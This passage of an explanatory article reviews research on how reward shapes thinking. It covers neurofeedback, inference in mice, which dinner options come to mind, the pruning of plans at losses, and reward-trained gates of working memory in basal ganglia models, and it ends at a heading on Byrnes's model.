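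Work with monkeys fits this explanation. According to Sitaram and colleagues, monkeys can learn to control a cursor with their neurons within a session if the task calls for combinations of activity they already produce. New combinations usually take several days. If thinking works the same way, reward should quickly make an idea more frequent if a person already has it occasionally, but slowly or not at all if their existing knowledge rarely leads to it.

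Many people never learn to control their brain activity through neurofeedback, and researchers disagree about whether a deliberate mental strategy helps. Neurofeedback failed in one of the experiments that came closest to trying to change a thought, *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative* (2022). People heard a story that could be about cheating or about paranoia, and the experimenters used rewarded feedback to try to push each person's brain activity towards one of the two interpretations. Over four runs, the activity did not move reliably in the assigned direction, and in the last run the group assigned to "cheating" scored slightly lower on that interpretation than the other group. It may be easier to train brain activity for a tilted stripe than for a view of someone's motives.

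### Using a brain state without knowing it

Reward can also teach a person to act on a pattern of brain activity without making the pattern more frequent. In *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (Cortese, Lau and Kawato, 2020), 18 people watched randomly moving dots, reported a direction of movement and then chose between two options, A and B. Just before the dots appeared, a program sorted the person's spontaneous brain activity into one of two classes. A was the better option for one class, and B for the other. The better option had an 80 per cent chance of winning 30 yen, and the other had a 20 per cent chance. None of the participants knew that the better option depended on the scan.

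In the first session, people chose the better option 52.4 per cent of the time, which was not reliably above chance. In the second, the figure was 53.9 per cent, a small but reliable difference from chance. Their reports of the dots' direction remained at chance. In a third session, the dots began to move in the direction that matched the person's brain state. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule, and the success rate rose to about 71 per cent.

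People learned only slightly before the third session, and their improvement from the first session to the second was not statistically significant by itself. But the simplest alternative explanations fit the results poorly. Repeating an option after a win and switching after a loss would have earned people less in the second session. The mix of brain states also did not become more lopsided over time, so people had not just learned to produce one state repeatedly. Cortese and colleagues conclude that people learned, with a lot of error, which action suited a brain state they could not report. The researchers also found that people whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely tended to choose better, but could not tell whether this ability helped the learning.

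### When a reward is information

In the mouse experiment, reward seems to strengthen whatever the brain has just done. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) describes a task in which reward guided choices in a different way.

Each mouse first chose left or right, which gave it access to one of two further ports, up or down. For some mice, left led to the up port 80 per cent of the time and to the down port 20 per cent of the time, and right did the reverse. Usually, one of the up and down ports gave water with a probability of 80 per cent and the other with a probability of 20 per cent. These probabilities sometimes swapped without any signal, and in some periods both ports gave water half the time. Which port was currently better was a hidden state, meaning that the mice could not see it but could work it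 out from where they had found water.

When a mouse went left, ended up at the down port against the odds, and got water, it became more likely to go right, the usual route to the down port. If reward only strengthened the choice that led to it, the mouse would have become more likely to go left again. The mice's dopamine also reflected the structure of the task. After a mouse had found water at one port, arriving at the other port on the next trial produced a smaller dopamine response, although nothing had happened there in the meantime. The mice seem to have understood that when one port is good, the other is bad.

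Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then stimulated the dopamine neurons of seven other mice on a quarter of trials. Mice were more likely to repeat a choice between left and right if the stimulation came just after it. Stimulation when the mouse learned whether it would get water had no detectable effect on its next choice, although water itself had a strong effect and produced the largest dopamine responses in the task. The results were about 20 times more probable if this later stimulation had no effect on choices than if it acted like a real reward. Suppressing dopamine at the same moment in another seven mice also did not change their choices.

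The stimulation did work. In a separate test, the same mice kept poking at a port that triggered it, and in the main task a burst at the outcome shortened the wait before their next trial. So dopamine affected how soon they started the next trial, but their choice of direction depended on something else.

### Evidence and reinforcement

An example shows the difference. Leaving out the periods when both ports were equally likely to give water, suppose that a mouse with no idea which port is better goes left and finds water at the down port. Water there is four times as likely if down is the better port (80 per cent against 20), so the probability that down is better rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the ports have not swapped by the next trial, going right will bring water about 61 per cent of the time and going left about 39 per cent. The mouse should therefore go right, even though it found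 water by going left.

Reinforcement favours whatever came just before the reward. When an animal uses a reward as evidence, the reward changes what the animal believes, which can favour an act it did not perform. Here the water is evidence of where to find more water, which is different from the theory that reward is evidence of what has value. In principle, a light that gave the same information would change the animal's choice just as much, but a burst of dopamine would not, because it does not indicate which port is good.

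In this task, getting no water is as informative as getting some, so an ideal reasoner would respond equally to both. The mice instead reacted much more to finding water than to finding none. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that the mice treated a failure at either port as the same event.

Using reward as evidence does not require planning either. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model in which a network representing the frontal cortex learned to predict what would happen next, while an actor and critic representing the basal ganglia learned from prediction errors. After training the model, they froze all its connections. It still changed its choices from trial to trial, because activity in its "cortex" tracked which port was better. It did not compare the likely results of going left and going right. Reinforcement had slowly trained the actor to respond quickly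 to information about recent rewards. When the researchers let simulated dopamine bursts change the connections, the results matched those from the mice. A burst at the down port made the model more likely to poke that port when it was lit, but did not affect its choice between left and right.

The neural law of effect could still be true, since dopamine just after a choice did reinforce that choice, and the mice in the 2024 experiment had already trained for four to six weeks. But the earlier result has two possible explanations. Athalye's mice could have learned that the low tone led to stimulation, or the dopamine could have strengthened the pattern without the mice learning this. Because the same pattern triggered the stimulation in every session, it should become more common under either explanation. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a task in which a reward for one pattern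 was a good reason to produce the other.

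## Human planning: which options come to mind and which are dropped

A mouse at a fork has both options in front of it, but a person deciding what to cook could make thousands of dishes and will think of perhaps four. Psychologists call those few the consideration set. The process that fills this set settles much of the decision, because nobody chooses a dish that never came to mind. The person may then think through the consequences of each option, and may drop one too early. Experiments suggest that reward affects both steps, even in people who know exactly what they are trying to achieve.

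### Options with a good record

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) proposed that cached values determine which options come to mind, and context-specific values determine which of those is chosen. For someone planning dinner, the cached value of steak is how good it has been on average at past dinners. Retrieving that value takes almost no effort, but it doesn't reflect the fact that tonight's guest is a vegetarian. Working out how good steak would be tonight takes longer, so people do it for only a few dishes. The proposal gives cached values and planning complementary roles, whereas researchers had usually treated them as rivals for control of behaviour.

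In the model, the chance that an option comes to mind first is its share of the total cached value:

P(option) = cached value of the option ÷ sum of all cached values

Suppose a cook knows three dishes, with cached values of 8 for steak, 6 for roast chicken and 1 for lentil curry, and each comes to mind with a probability proportional to its value. If a vegetarian is coming to dinner, the curry is the best choice, but it comes to mind first only one time in 15. If the cook thinks of two different dishes before deciding, the curry is one of them about 19 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the cook compares only steak and chicken, neither of which suits the guest. A real cook would probably notice this and keep thinking, and Morris and colleagues expect that people often alternate between generating options and judging them until one is good enough.

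A simulation shows why it could help to consider only a few options, chosen by their cached values. Each simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the present context took one unit, performing an action took 25, and looking up cached values took no time. An agent that evaluated everything found the best action but had time to perform it only once. An agent that relied on cached values alone could act 41 times but often chose badly. Evaluating five options before each action left time for 34 actions. Unless cached values matched the present context perfectly, agents gained the most reward by evaluating between 2 and 12 options, and they did much better when those options were chosen by cached value than at random.

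The result depends on how long acting takes and how many options there are. Pure habit can do better than the mixed strategy when acting is very quick, and evaluating every option does nearly as well when there are only 20 options and acting is slow. The simulation leaves out decisions that people make once in a lifetime, such as where to go to college. Its agents always considered the options with the highest cached values, whereas the formula above gives every option some chance of being considered, so the simulation supports the division of labour more than the exact sampling rule.

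### Dinner after dental surgery

To find out whether people work this way, Morris and colleagues adapted the devaluation test. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and that the doctor had told them to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needs a lot of chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general, and again for how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions. The two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation .07), so the researchers could estimate the influence of each separately.

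The analysis included 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent were above the midpoint of the scale in general value and 13 per cent were below it. In context-specific value, 49 per cent were above the midpoint and 33 per cent were below it. In a statistical model that included both ratings, the standardised effect on coming to mind was .47 for general value and .16 for context-specific value. Of the foods that people finally chose, however, 85 per cent were above the midpoint in context-specific value, and higher general value gave a food no detectable advantage once it had come to mind.

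The smaller effect of .16 suggests that people can partly search their memory for what suits the occasion, perhaps by thinking of dry or crispy foods. But their own tastes also influence what comes to mind, even when those tastes are irrelevant. In a second experiment, people chose a dinner for a friend with similar restrictions, knowing they would not eat any of it themselves. How much they liked a food still had an effect of .57 on whether it came to mind, compared with .17 for how well it suited the friend.

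These experiments do not show which foods failed to come to mind. If people know more dishes that they like than dishes that they dislike, even a random search of memory would produce mostly liked ones. People also eat their favourite foods more often, so familiarity might explain the result. A third experiment tested the familiarity explanation by asking how often people ate each food. Frequency had an effect of .12, and general value still had an effect of .34.

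### Training the value of a month

For a cleaner test, Morris and colleagues used the months of the year, because everyone knows all twelve. They randomly gave each month a value from 1 to 12 points, which later converted to money. People learned the values over 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The payment ranged from one cent for A to 26 cents for Z, so the best answer was May, which paid 25 cents. The experimenters told them that the earlier points had nothing to do with this task. Afterwards, people went through the months and reported which ones had come to mind.

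Months that had earned more points came to mind more often. Among the 324 people in the analysis, the estimated odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.4 times those for a 1-point month. Once a month had come to mind, its third letter affected whether people chose it, but its old points had no detectable effect.

The effect is small, and a repeat with 373 people found a weaker one that was only just statistically significant. Across the first three experiments with months, people were also somewhat more likely to think of the very worst months than of mediocre ones, so an extreme value may make an option memorable even when that value is low.

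Another experiment, with 1,787 people in the analysis, compared months that earned points with months that lost them. The better months again came to mind more often among those that earned points, but the experiment detected no such advantage for the months that lost the fewest points. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may tend to think of both good options and extreme ones, and that these two tendencies cancelled out for losses, or that only cached values learned from gains affect what comes to mind.

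People tend to think of options they like even when they are looking for bad ones. In one experiment, some people named the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and others named the dinner they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as people looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. If value were just another feature people could use to search their memory, they should be able to search for low values as easily as high ones, just as a car buyer can search for cars below a certain price as easily as above it. A version using months whose values people had learned in training pointed in the same direction, but the researchers collected those data in two rounds, and the result was significant in only one.

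### Can people report what came to mind?

All nine experiments relied on people's memory of their own thoughts. In a pilot study with 599 people, participants reported considering 3.7 foods on average, and more when they had more time to decide. This suggests that the reports follow real thinking to some extent, but a bias in memory could still be mistaken for a bias in thinking. For example, someone may find it easier to remember having thought of a favourite food, or may mistake the familiarity of a high-scoring month for having thought of it a minute earlier.

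Asking people to list their thoughts as they decide would rely less on memory, but it might change the decision. The 2026 article *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* adds that such lists are hard to compare with theories of decision-making, which are usually numerical. It favours random generation, in which people repeatedly produce examples, so that researchers can study the sequence directly. Evidence from brain damage avoids the problem differently. Morris and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which patients with damage to a frontal region that is crucial for storing values struggled to generate options.

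### Rats and the paths they might take

In rats, researchers can observe some of the alternatives as they arise. Many neurons in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, fire when the animal is in a particular place, but they can also fire briefly when it is somewhere else. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes how, as rats approached a fork, the activity represented their current location, then the left path, then the current location again, then the right path.

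Comrie, Monroe and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands*, found that the balance between such alternatives changes with their value. Comrie's thesis, *Generative Neural Activity Patterns in the Hippocampus* (2024), describes the experiment more fully. Five rats were placed in a maze with three Y-shaped patches, each with two ports that could give a reward. Each port had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of giving a reward, and the experimenters changed these chances without warning every 60 or 80 trials. The rats usually went back and forth between the two ports of one patch and occasionally left for another.

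As a rat ran towards the fork where it could stay in its patch or leave, the researchers used the activity of its neurons to work out which path the hippocampus was representing. When the rat stayed, the way out accounted for an average of 20 to 30 per cent of the activity that represented a path ahead. Over the 20 trials before a rat left, leaving became more valuable relative to staying, and the hippocampus became about 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to represent the way out. By the last of these trials, it represented the two paths almost equally. The way out's share fell again after the rat had settled in a new patch. The balance between the two paths on one trial helped predict whether the rat would leave on the next, several seconds later.

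This fits the idea that more valuable options come to mind more often, and it does not depend on anyone's memory. It is weaker evidence that the value is cached. The rats' choices best fitted a model in which a reward at one port changed the expected value of the others, because when one patch was good, the others tended to be worse. That model is closer to inference about the whole maze than to a stored average for each path. The researchers also recorded the activity without altering it, so the activity might reflect a decision already forming rather than contribute to it.

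Value was not the only influence. The places represented in the rat's brain activity were furthest away just after it entered a new patch, when it had the most to learn about the rewards there. This activity did not predict which patch the rat would visit next. Some alternatives may therefore be represented because they are useful for learning, whether or not the animal is about to choose them.

### Plans that stop at a loss

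Evaluating an option that comes to mind may take several steps of thought. Planners often picture the possibilities as a tree that branches at each choice. Pruning the tree means stopping before the end of a branch. Eight successive choices between two moves make 256 possible sequences, too many for a person to follow them all. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked whether people stop following a branch when they reach a large loss, even if a larger gain comes after it.

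Forty-six people saw six boxes on a screen, each representing a state. In each state, pressing one of two keys led to one of two other states, and the same key always led to the same place. Each move won or lost a fixed amount of money. Some moves won 140 or 20 pence, some lost 20, and three lost a much larger sum, which was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. People first practised until they could reach a target state in nine of ten attempts, so they knew the map well. On each problem, they started in a random state and had to earn as much as possible in a given number of moves, from two to eight. In half of the problems, they had to enter their last two to four moves all at once, without seeing any results in between.

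In the pruning model, a person adds up the outcomes along a path but may stop looking after any move:

value of a move = its immediate outcome + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation

Here p is the chance that the search stops after that move, in which case everything beyond it counts as zero. The model has one value of p after a large loss and another after any other outcome. If people prune specifically at losses, p should be higher after a large loss.

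Suppose one path loses 70 pence and then wins 140, while another loses 20 and then wins 20. Someone who follows both to the end sees totals of +70 and 0 and takes the first. Someone who abandons the first path at the loss sees −70 and takes the second, ending up 70 pence worse off than if they had taken the first. This can happen even if the search only sometimes stops at the large loss. If p, the probability of stopping the search, is 0.6 after the large loss and 0.2 elsewhere, the estimated value of the first path is −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and that of the second is −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4, so the poorer path still looks better. If p were 0.2 everywhere, the first path's estimated value would be +42, and the person would choose it.

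Huys and colleagues estimated both chances of stopping for each person from the person's choices.

| Large loss (pence) | Total if a gain of 140 follows | People with a higher estimated chance of stopping after a large loss than elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| −70 | +70 | 14 of 15 |
| −100 | +40 | 12 of 16 |
| −140 | 0 | 14 of 15 |

In the group that could lose 140 pence, pruning was harmless, because there was always an equally good path that avoided the loss. In the other two groups it cost money, and 26 of the 31 people still seem to have done it. Making pruning more expensive did not detectably reduce it. Huys and colleagues therefore call it Pavlovian. They compare it to the behaviour of pigeons that keep pecking at a light that predicts food, even when every peck cancels the food. On this view, imagining a loss inhibits the thought that led to it, whatever the thought might have led to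 next. (Byrnes's theory extends a similar idea to unpleasant thoughts in general.)

In a three-move problem, people who could lose 70 pence often accepted that large loss at the start to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain. The model can reproduce this pattern with fixed chances of stopping, because those chances combine differently along longer paths.

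### Dislike of losses, and a pull towards good places

Ordinary loss aversion could produce similar choices. A path with a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 is worth −100 both to someone who ignores the gain and to someone who considers both outcomes but feels the loss as if it were 240. To separate these explanations, Huys and colleagues added a separate subjective weight for each outcome to the model. The large loss then counted about 1.4 times as much as the large gain, but the model still explained the choices better when it also included pruning.

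They found a second effect that resembles the cached values in the dinner experiments. Moving from state 6 to state 1 cost 20 pence but usually opened the way to a gain of 140 pence. With at least two moves left, people rightly made that move about 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, it lost 20 pence while the alternative won 20, but people still made it about 40 per cent of the time. State 1 seems to have attracted them because of what had usually followed it, although they could have worked out that nothing would follow this time. The model predicted 91 per cent of people's choices when it included this attraction, compared with 77 per cent for a model in which people always planned through to the last move.

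Ten years later, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues gave the task to 30 people with depression and 31 without in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022). Both groups pruned at large losses, and the healthy group's chance of stopping there was around 0.6, as in the worked example. But adding a term for the extra attraction to certain states did not improve the model enough to justify the complexity, so that finding looks less secure.

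The two experiments also differ on how people weigh losses. In the 2022 experiment, people weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, the reverse of loss aversion. Faulkner and colleagues note that the task makes it hard to separate pruning from a preference for risk. The 2012 experiment found more pruning in healthy people with mild depressive symptoms, but in 2022 depressed and healthy people pruned about equally.

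The replication used only the loss of 140 pence, so it confirms that people prune but not that they prune even when doing so loses them money, which is the main evidence that pruning is a reflex. According to a University of Oxford announcement of a talk by Jonathan Roiser, who worked on both experiments, a brain-imaging study found that every participant planned worse when the best sequence required accepting a large loss. Independent tests of pruning that loses money would be stronger evidence, because several of the same researchers worked on the 2012 and 2022 experiments.

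### Is pruning a sensible use of time?

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, explain pruning without assuming it is a reflex. In their account, a planner looks further along a branch only if what it might find is worth the time, and it uses cached values for everything beyond the point where the search stops.

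A simplified example shows how this leads to pruning at losses. Suppose the best path found so far is worth 10 pence. Another path begins with a loss of 70, and what follows is equally likely to be worth 0 or 140, so the whole path is worth either −70 or +70. Without looking, the planner would take the 10 pence. If it looked, it would gain 70 half the time and otherwise take the 10 pence, for an average of 40. Looking is therefore worth 30 pence, and the planner should do it if the time it takes is worth less than that. If the path begins with a loss of 140 instead, it is worth −140 or 0, both less than 10, so the planner has no reason to look.

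In simulations of the six-state task, these planners pruned more when the loss was larger and less when they could hold more branches in memory. Like the people in the 2012 experiment, they found the best sequence less often when it contained a large loss or had many steps, although they did better than people on short problems. The account also explains why planning becomes shallower under time pressure and after long practice. Practice makes cached values more reliable, so there is less to gain from looking ahead.

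The two research teams interpret the same data differently. Sezener and colleagues note that people avoided the best sequences less when the loss was small, and conclude that people prune less when pruning would make them miss more reward. Huys and colleagues had already argued that a fixed reflex would produce the same pattern, because a loss of 70 lowers a path's apparent value less than a loss of 140 does. Letting the chance of stopping differ between the groups of participants did not improve their model enough to justify the change. This favours a reflex, but with about 15 people in each group, they could have missed a modest adjustment.

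The 2019 account also fits poorly with a result from Huys and colleagues. When they used learned values to fill in for the parts of the tree that people had not searched, their model explained the choices no better. An experiment could separate the theories by keeping the loss the same and changing what people have learned to expect after it. If large gains usually follow, a sensible planner should learn to search beyond the loss, while a reflex should keep stopping the search there.

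### What the goal controls

In these experiments, the final choice is the clearest sign of an explicit goal. People followed the doctor's restrictions immediately when they chose a food, without first having to eat an unsuitable dinner and learn from it. The foods that came to mind changed much less, even though the same person listed them and made the choice within 30 seconds. Researchers who applied the devaluation test to the choice alone would conclude that it was goal-directed, but if they applied it to the list of options, they would mostly find a habit.

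In the six-state task, the goal of earning money guided people's search as well as their choice, since a look-ahead model fitted their moves far better than a model of pure habit. But the goal did not fully control where the search stopped. Past reward may also have drawn people towards states that had usually paid well, though the replication weakens the evidence for this. People would find it hard to notice such influences in themselves. For example, a cook who thinks only of steak and chicken can give good reasons for preferring one to the other without noticing that curry never came to mind.

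## How reward trains the gates of working memory

A cook who thinks of lentil curry has to keep the idea in mind while checking it against the guest's diet and the contents of the fridge. This takes working memory, which holds information briefly while we use it. Working memory has room for only a few items, so something has to determine what gets in, how long it stays and when it affects behaviour. In one influential family of models, circuits in the basal ganglia act as gates to working memory, and dopamine trains these gates.

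### A loop with a brake

When a monkey has to remember where a light appeared, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex keep firing after the light has gone. They sustain this activity by exciting one another. In *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly describe an experiment in which researchers blocked NMDA receptors, which help active neurons stay active, in one layer of this cortex. The persistent firing stopped, and the monkeys did worse on a memory task.

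Working memory has to withstand distraction but also change quickly when something important happens. A gate can meet both demands by staying closed most of the time and opening briefly to let in something new.

The basal ganglia are well placed to act as gates. Within them, the striatum receives signals from the cortex, and the globus pallidus sends signals back to the cortex through the thalamus (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*). The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus. When activity in the striatum lifts this inhibition, the thalamus and cortex can excite each other, which strengthens whatever pattern the cortex is already carrying. In the motor system, many researchers think lifting the inhibition starts a movement. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* points out that the loops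 through prefrontal cortex have very similar anatomy, so the machinery that selects movements may also select what a person keeps in mind.

Some earlier models used dopamine itself as the gate. But dopamine neurons reach most of the prefrontal cortex and tend to fire together, so a burst would open every gate at once. Hazy and colleagues explain why this is a problem for many tasks, such as 1-2-AX, in which a person sees a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and if it was 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. The person has to remember the digit while the letters keep changing, but opening a single gate to let in a letter would erase the digit. The basal ganglia have many parallel loops with the cortex, so they could update one item and leave another alone.

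### Gates that learn

In *Making working memory work*, O'Reilly and Frank (2006) built a network on this idea and trained it on 1-2-AX. They wanted to avoid a homunculus, an imaginary person in the head who already knows what is worth remembering. In their model, a critic learns which patterns in the prefrontal cortex matter for the task and trains an actor that operates the gates. The network's performance compared well with that of standard methods for training neural networks on sequences.

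*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) adapted the model to a task psychologists often give to people. The network sees several coloured bars, one after another, each at a different angle. It then sees a grey bar at one of those angles and has to report the colour that went with that angle.

The model's prefrontal cortex consists of groups of neurons called stripes, each of which can hold one colour. Every stripe has an input gate, which determines whether it stores the current colour, and an output gate, which determines whether its contents affect the answer. Two opposing sets of units in the striatum control each gate. Go units remove inhibition from the thalamus, and NoGo units maintain it. The gate opens if the Go units are more active.

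These units respond to the angle of the bar, so the network can learn to send the colours of vertical bars to one stripe and those of horizontal bars to another. It can later use the angle to find the right colour. Reward trains only the gates, while the network learns to reproduce the colours from examples that come with the correct answer.

### One trial, from storage to reward

Suppose the network has two stripes and its first input is a green vertical bar. Green briefly activates neurons in both stripes, but the Go units win only at the first stripe's input gate, so the first stripe keeps green and the second stripe's activity fades. The connections that contributed to this decision receive a temporary tag, the eligibility trace described earlier.

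A red horizontal bar appears next. The second stripe's gate opens and the first stripe's stays closed, so the network now holds both colours. A few seconds later, a grey vertical bar appears. The first stripe's output gate opens, the network outputs "green", and tags mark this decision as well.

The reward depends on how close the answer is to the true colour. Suppose the critic predicted a reward of 0.5 and the network receives 0.9. The prediction error is +0.4, and a burst of dopamine reaches the whole striatum, strengthening the tagged connections to Go units. If the answer had been poor, the error would have been negative, and a dip in dopamine would have strengthened the connections to NoGo units instead.

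Soni and Frank measure how strongly the network favours opening a gate by comparing the total strength of the two sets of connections:

preference for opening = (Go − NoGo) ÷ (Go + NoGo)

If NoGo is larger, the preference counts as zero. As an invented example, suppose the connections from "vertical" to the first stripe's input gate add up to 6 for Go and 4 for NoGo. The preference is (6 − 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.20. If the burst raises the Go total to 6.4, the preference rises to 2.4 ÷ 10.4, or about 0.23. If a dip instead raises the NoGo total to 4.4, the preference falls to about 0.15.

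The burst makes the first stripe more likely to open for the next vertical bar, whatever its colour. It carries no information about green and doesn't make the network more likely to represent green. In the mouse experiment by Athalye and colleagues, reward made a particular pattern of activity more frequent. In this network, reward changes how the gates handle patterns that come from elsewhere.

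The network doesn't need an explicit goal. Its gates work much like cached values, so if correct answers stopped earning reward, it would keep storing colours until enough negative errors had retrained it. In people, however, working memory also holds explicit goals. Hazy and colleagues define it as the processes that keep goals and subgoals in mind during planning and action. If reward trains these gates in people, a habit could determine which goal a person pursues at a given moment.

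### Why more room may not help

A single reward has to train several decisions. If the network correctly stores green but opens the wrong output gate, its answer is wrong, and the dip in dopamine also penalizes the decision to store green. When there are more items than stripes, even a network that stores items sensibly will often be asked about one it hasn't stored. After enough of these failures, the networks in Soni and Frank's simulations began to leave stripes empty, which the researchers compare to giving up.

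Adding stripes also makes it harder for a network to open only the right output gate. Soni and Frank gave some networks eight stripes for four items, twice as many as they needed. These networks opened an average of 2.53 output gates when they answered, compared with 1.08 for networks with two stripes, so their answers often blended the right colour with others. An approximately correct blend still earned a reward, which reinforced all the gates that had opened.

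Soni and Frank also use a calculation to explain why extra stripes make learning harder. Suppose a network stores each item in a random stripe and then reads from a random stripe. With two items and two stripes, the first item survives half the time and the network reads from the right stripe half the time, so it succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With eight stripes, the rate is 7/8 × 1/8, or about 11 per cent. But with four items, the same formula gives about 6 per cent for two stripes and 8 per cent for eight. Random guessing therefore can't explain why eight stripes helped so little with four items. The habit of opening several gates at once is a better explanation.

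People can usually hold only three or four separate items in working memory, although the prefrontal cortex has far more groups of neurons than that. Soni and Frank suggest that the limit comes from the difficulty of learning to manage many stores rather than from a shortage of them. They describe this idea as somewhat speculative.

### Learning when to merge

People sometimes get round the limit by chunking, which means storing similar items together. Suppose a network with two stripes has to remember colours at 100, 120 and 250 degrees on a colour wheel. If it stores the first two exactly and loses the third, it must guess the third, with an average error of 90 degrees. The average error across all three colours is then 30 degrees. If it instead merges the first two into one colour at 110 degrees, it can also store the third exactly. The errors are 10, 10 and 0 degrees, which average less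 than 7.

Soni and Frank added a layer of neurons that receives both the colour on display and the colours already in memory. If the new colour is close to a stored one, their patterns overlap and the layer's activity shifts towards the stored colour. If the two are far apart, the layer represents the new colour almost unchanged. One of the network's two stripes receives input from this layer and the other receives the original colour, so the network can store either version. The comparison network also has two stripes, but both receive the original colour.

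The researchers trained at least 80 networks of each kind, with different random starting connections, on 50,000 trials each. Some networks had to remember two colours, some three and some four. With two colours, the networks that could merge did about as well as the others but were slightly less precise. With three or four, the networks that could merge guessed less often than the others and gave more answers that were almost exactly right. Soni and Frank report the improvement as a change in the spread of errors, not as a number of extra items remembered.

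Merging two colours also improved memory for a third. Networks that could merge made smaller errors on the colour they had to report when the other colours were similar to each other, but they had no advantage when the other colours were too different to merge.

The ability to merge helped even when both kinds of network had four stripes for four colours. The comparison between a merging network with two stripes and an ordinary network with eight is less clear, because the merging network gave more precise answers but guessed slightly more. That comparison is also biased in favour of the merging network, because it left out trials with no answer, which were about 24 per cent of the merging network's trials and 12 per cent of the ordinary network's.

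The researchers fixed in advance how similar two colours had to be to merge, but the networks learned from reward when to store the merged version. Networks trained on two colours came to slightly favour the stripe with the original colour, while those trained on three or four increasingly favoured the stripe with the merged colour. According to Soni and Frank, a 2018 study found that people also adjust their chunking from trial to trial in response to reward. But people can do the colour task after hearing the instructions, while the networks had to learn everything from scratch.

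### Changing the dopamine signal

Soni and Frank then varied how strongly bursts and dips in dopamine affected learning. With two colours to remember, the networks did best when bursts and dips had about equal effects. With three or four, the networks succeeded less often and did best when bursts had a somewhat stronger effect than dips. When dips had a much stronger effect, too many storage decisions ended in punishment, and even the networks that could merge colours stopped making full use of their stripes and lost their advantage.

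This suggests a possible explanation for the working memory problems that often accompany Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, all of which can involve altered dopamine signalling. Patients might have enough capacity but have learned to use it poorly. The simulations included no patients, and the closest evidence that Soni and Frank cite concerns movement. When rodents lose dopamine, learning can gradually degrade actions that used to work well.

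### Which links have support from brains

Brain studies support several parts of the model. Soni and Frank cite imaging studies that connect the human basal ganglia with keeping distractions out of working memory and with selecting among items already in it. They also cite rodent experiments indicating that working memory depends on the striatum and thalamus, and human studies in which dopamine in the striatum affected gating. People's response times fit the idea of a gate that is normally closed. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* reports that opening the gate seems to slow people's decisions, although part of this slowing may come from switching between kinds of trial.

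The basal ganglia's control over what enters memory is less certain. Hazy and colleagues note that signals from the basal ganglia, after passing through the thalamus, may mainly affect the cortical neurons that send information out. If so, the basal ganglia would control the output gates, while a different route through the thalamus would control storage. Memories also sometimes seem to survive periods with little or no sustained firing, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between neurons.

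The brake analogy may also be too simple. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, points out that many of the basal ganglia's output neurons become more active during behaviour, whereas they should become less active if the basal ganglia worked only by releasing the thalamus. He proposes that each output neuron adjusts how much a particular pattern of influence contributes to activity elsewhere, more like a volume control than a gate.

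Only simulations have followed the whole chain, from a reward through altered connections in the striatum to a different item in memory.

### When memory guides the reward

Influence may also run in the other direction, from what someone has in mind to what a reward teaches. If a colleague answers an email unusually quickly, the sender might credit the subject line, the layout or the time of day. Shibata, Klar and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory as a representational template for reinforcement learning*, use this example to suggest that people credit whatever distinctions they are holding in working memory. (The first author is Kengo Shibata, not the Shibata of the neurofeedback experiments.)

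In the experiment, 55 people saw a red or blue square or diamond and clicked left or right to win points. The feedback was 80 per cent reliable, and the rule changed after each block of 32 trials. In half of the blocks, a single feature determined the correct side, so red might mean left and blue right. In the others, the correct side depended on the combination of colour and shape. For example, red squares and blue diamonds might go left, and red diamonds and blue squares right.

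After each choice, people also had to recall the shape they had just seen. In some blocks, the memory test showed only a colour or only an outline, which encouraged people to remember the features separately. In others, it showed complete coloured shapes. The test did not affect which side was correct.

The trials in which both features had changed were the most informative. Suppose a person clicks left for a red square, wins, and then sees a blue diamond. If they credited the win to "red" or to "square", they should click right. If they are following a rule about combinations, they should click left again, because the correct side was always the same for red squares and blue diamonds. The researchers therefore measured how much more often people repeated their last choice after a win than after a loss.

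When the rule concerned a single feature, people came closer to the ideal strategy in blocks that tested their memory for separate features (odds ratio 1.31). Remembering whole objects did not produce a similar benefit for rules about combinations. A matching memory test also did not make people's choices more accurate, although the researchers had predicted it would. Testing people's memory for colour on a trial did not make them learn more about colour, so the effect seems to come from the general format of the memory and not from attention to one feature.

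The finding is therefore modest, and it leaves open when working memory has its effect. A reward might change only the values of whatever the person is holding in mind, such as "red" and "square". Or it might change the values of both features and combinations, with working memory determining which values affect the next choice. Shibata and colleagues could not rule out the second possibility. An experimenter could test it by changing the format in which people hold the shape in mind between the reward and the next choice.

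## Byrnes's model: each thought is graded, then kept or discarded

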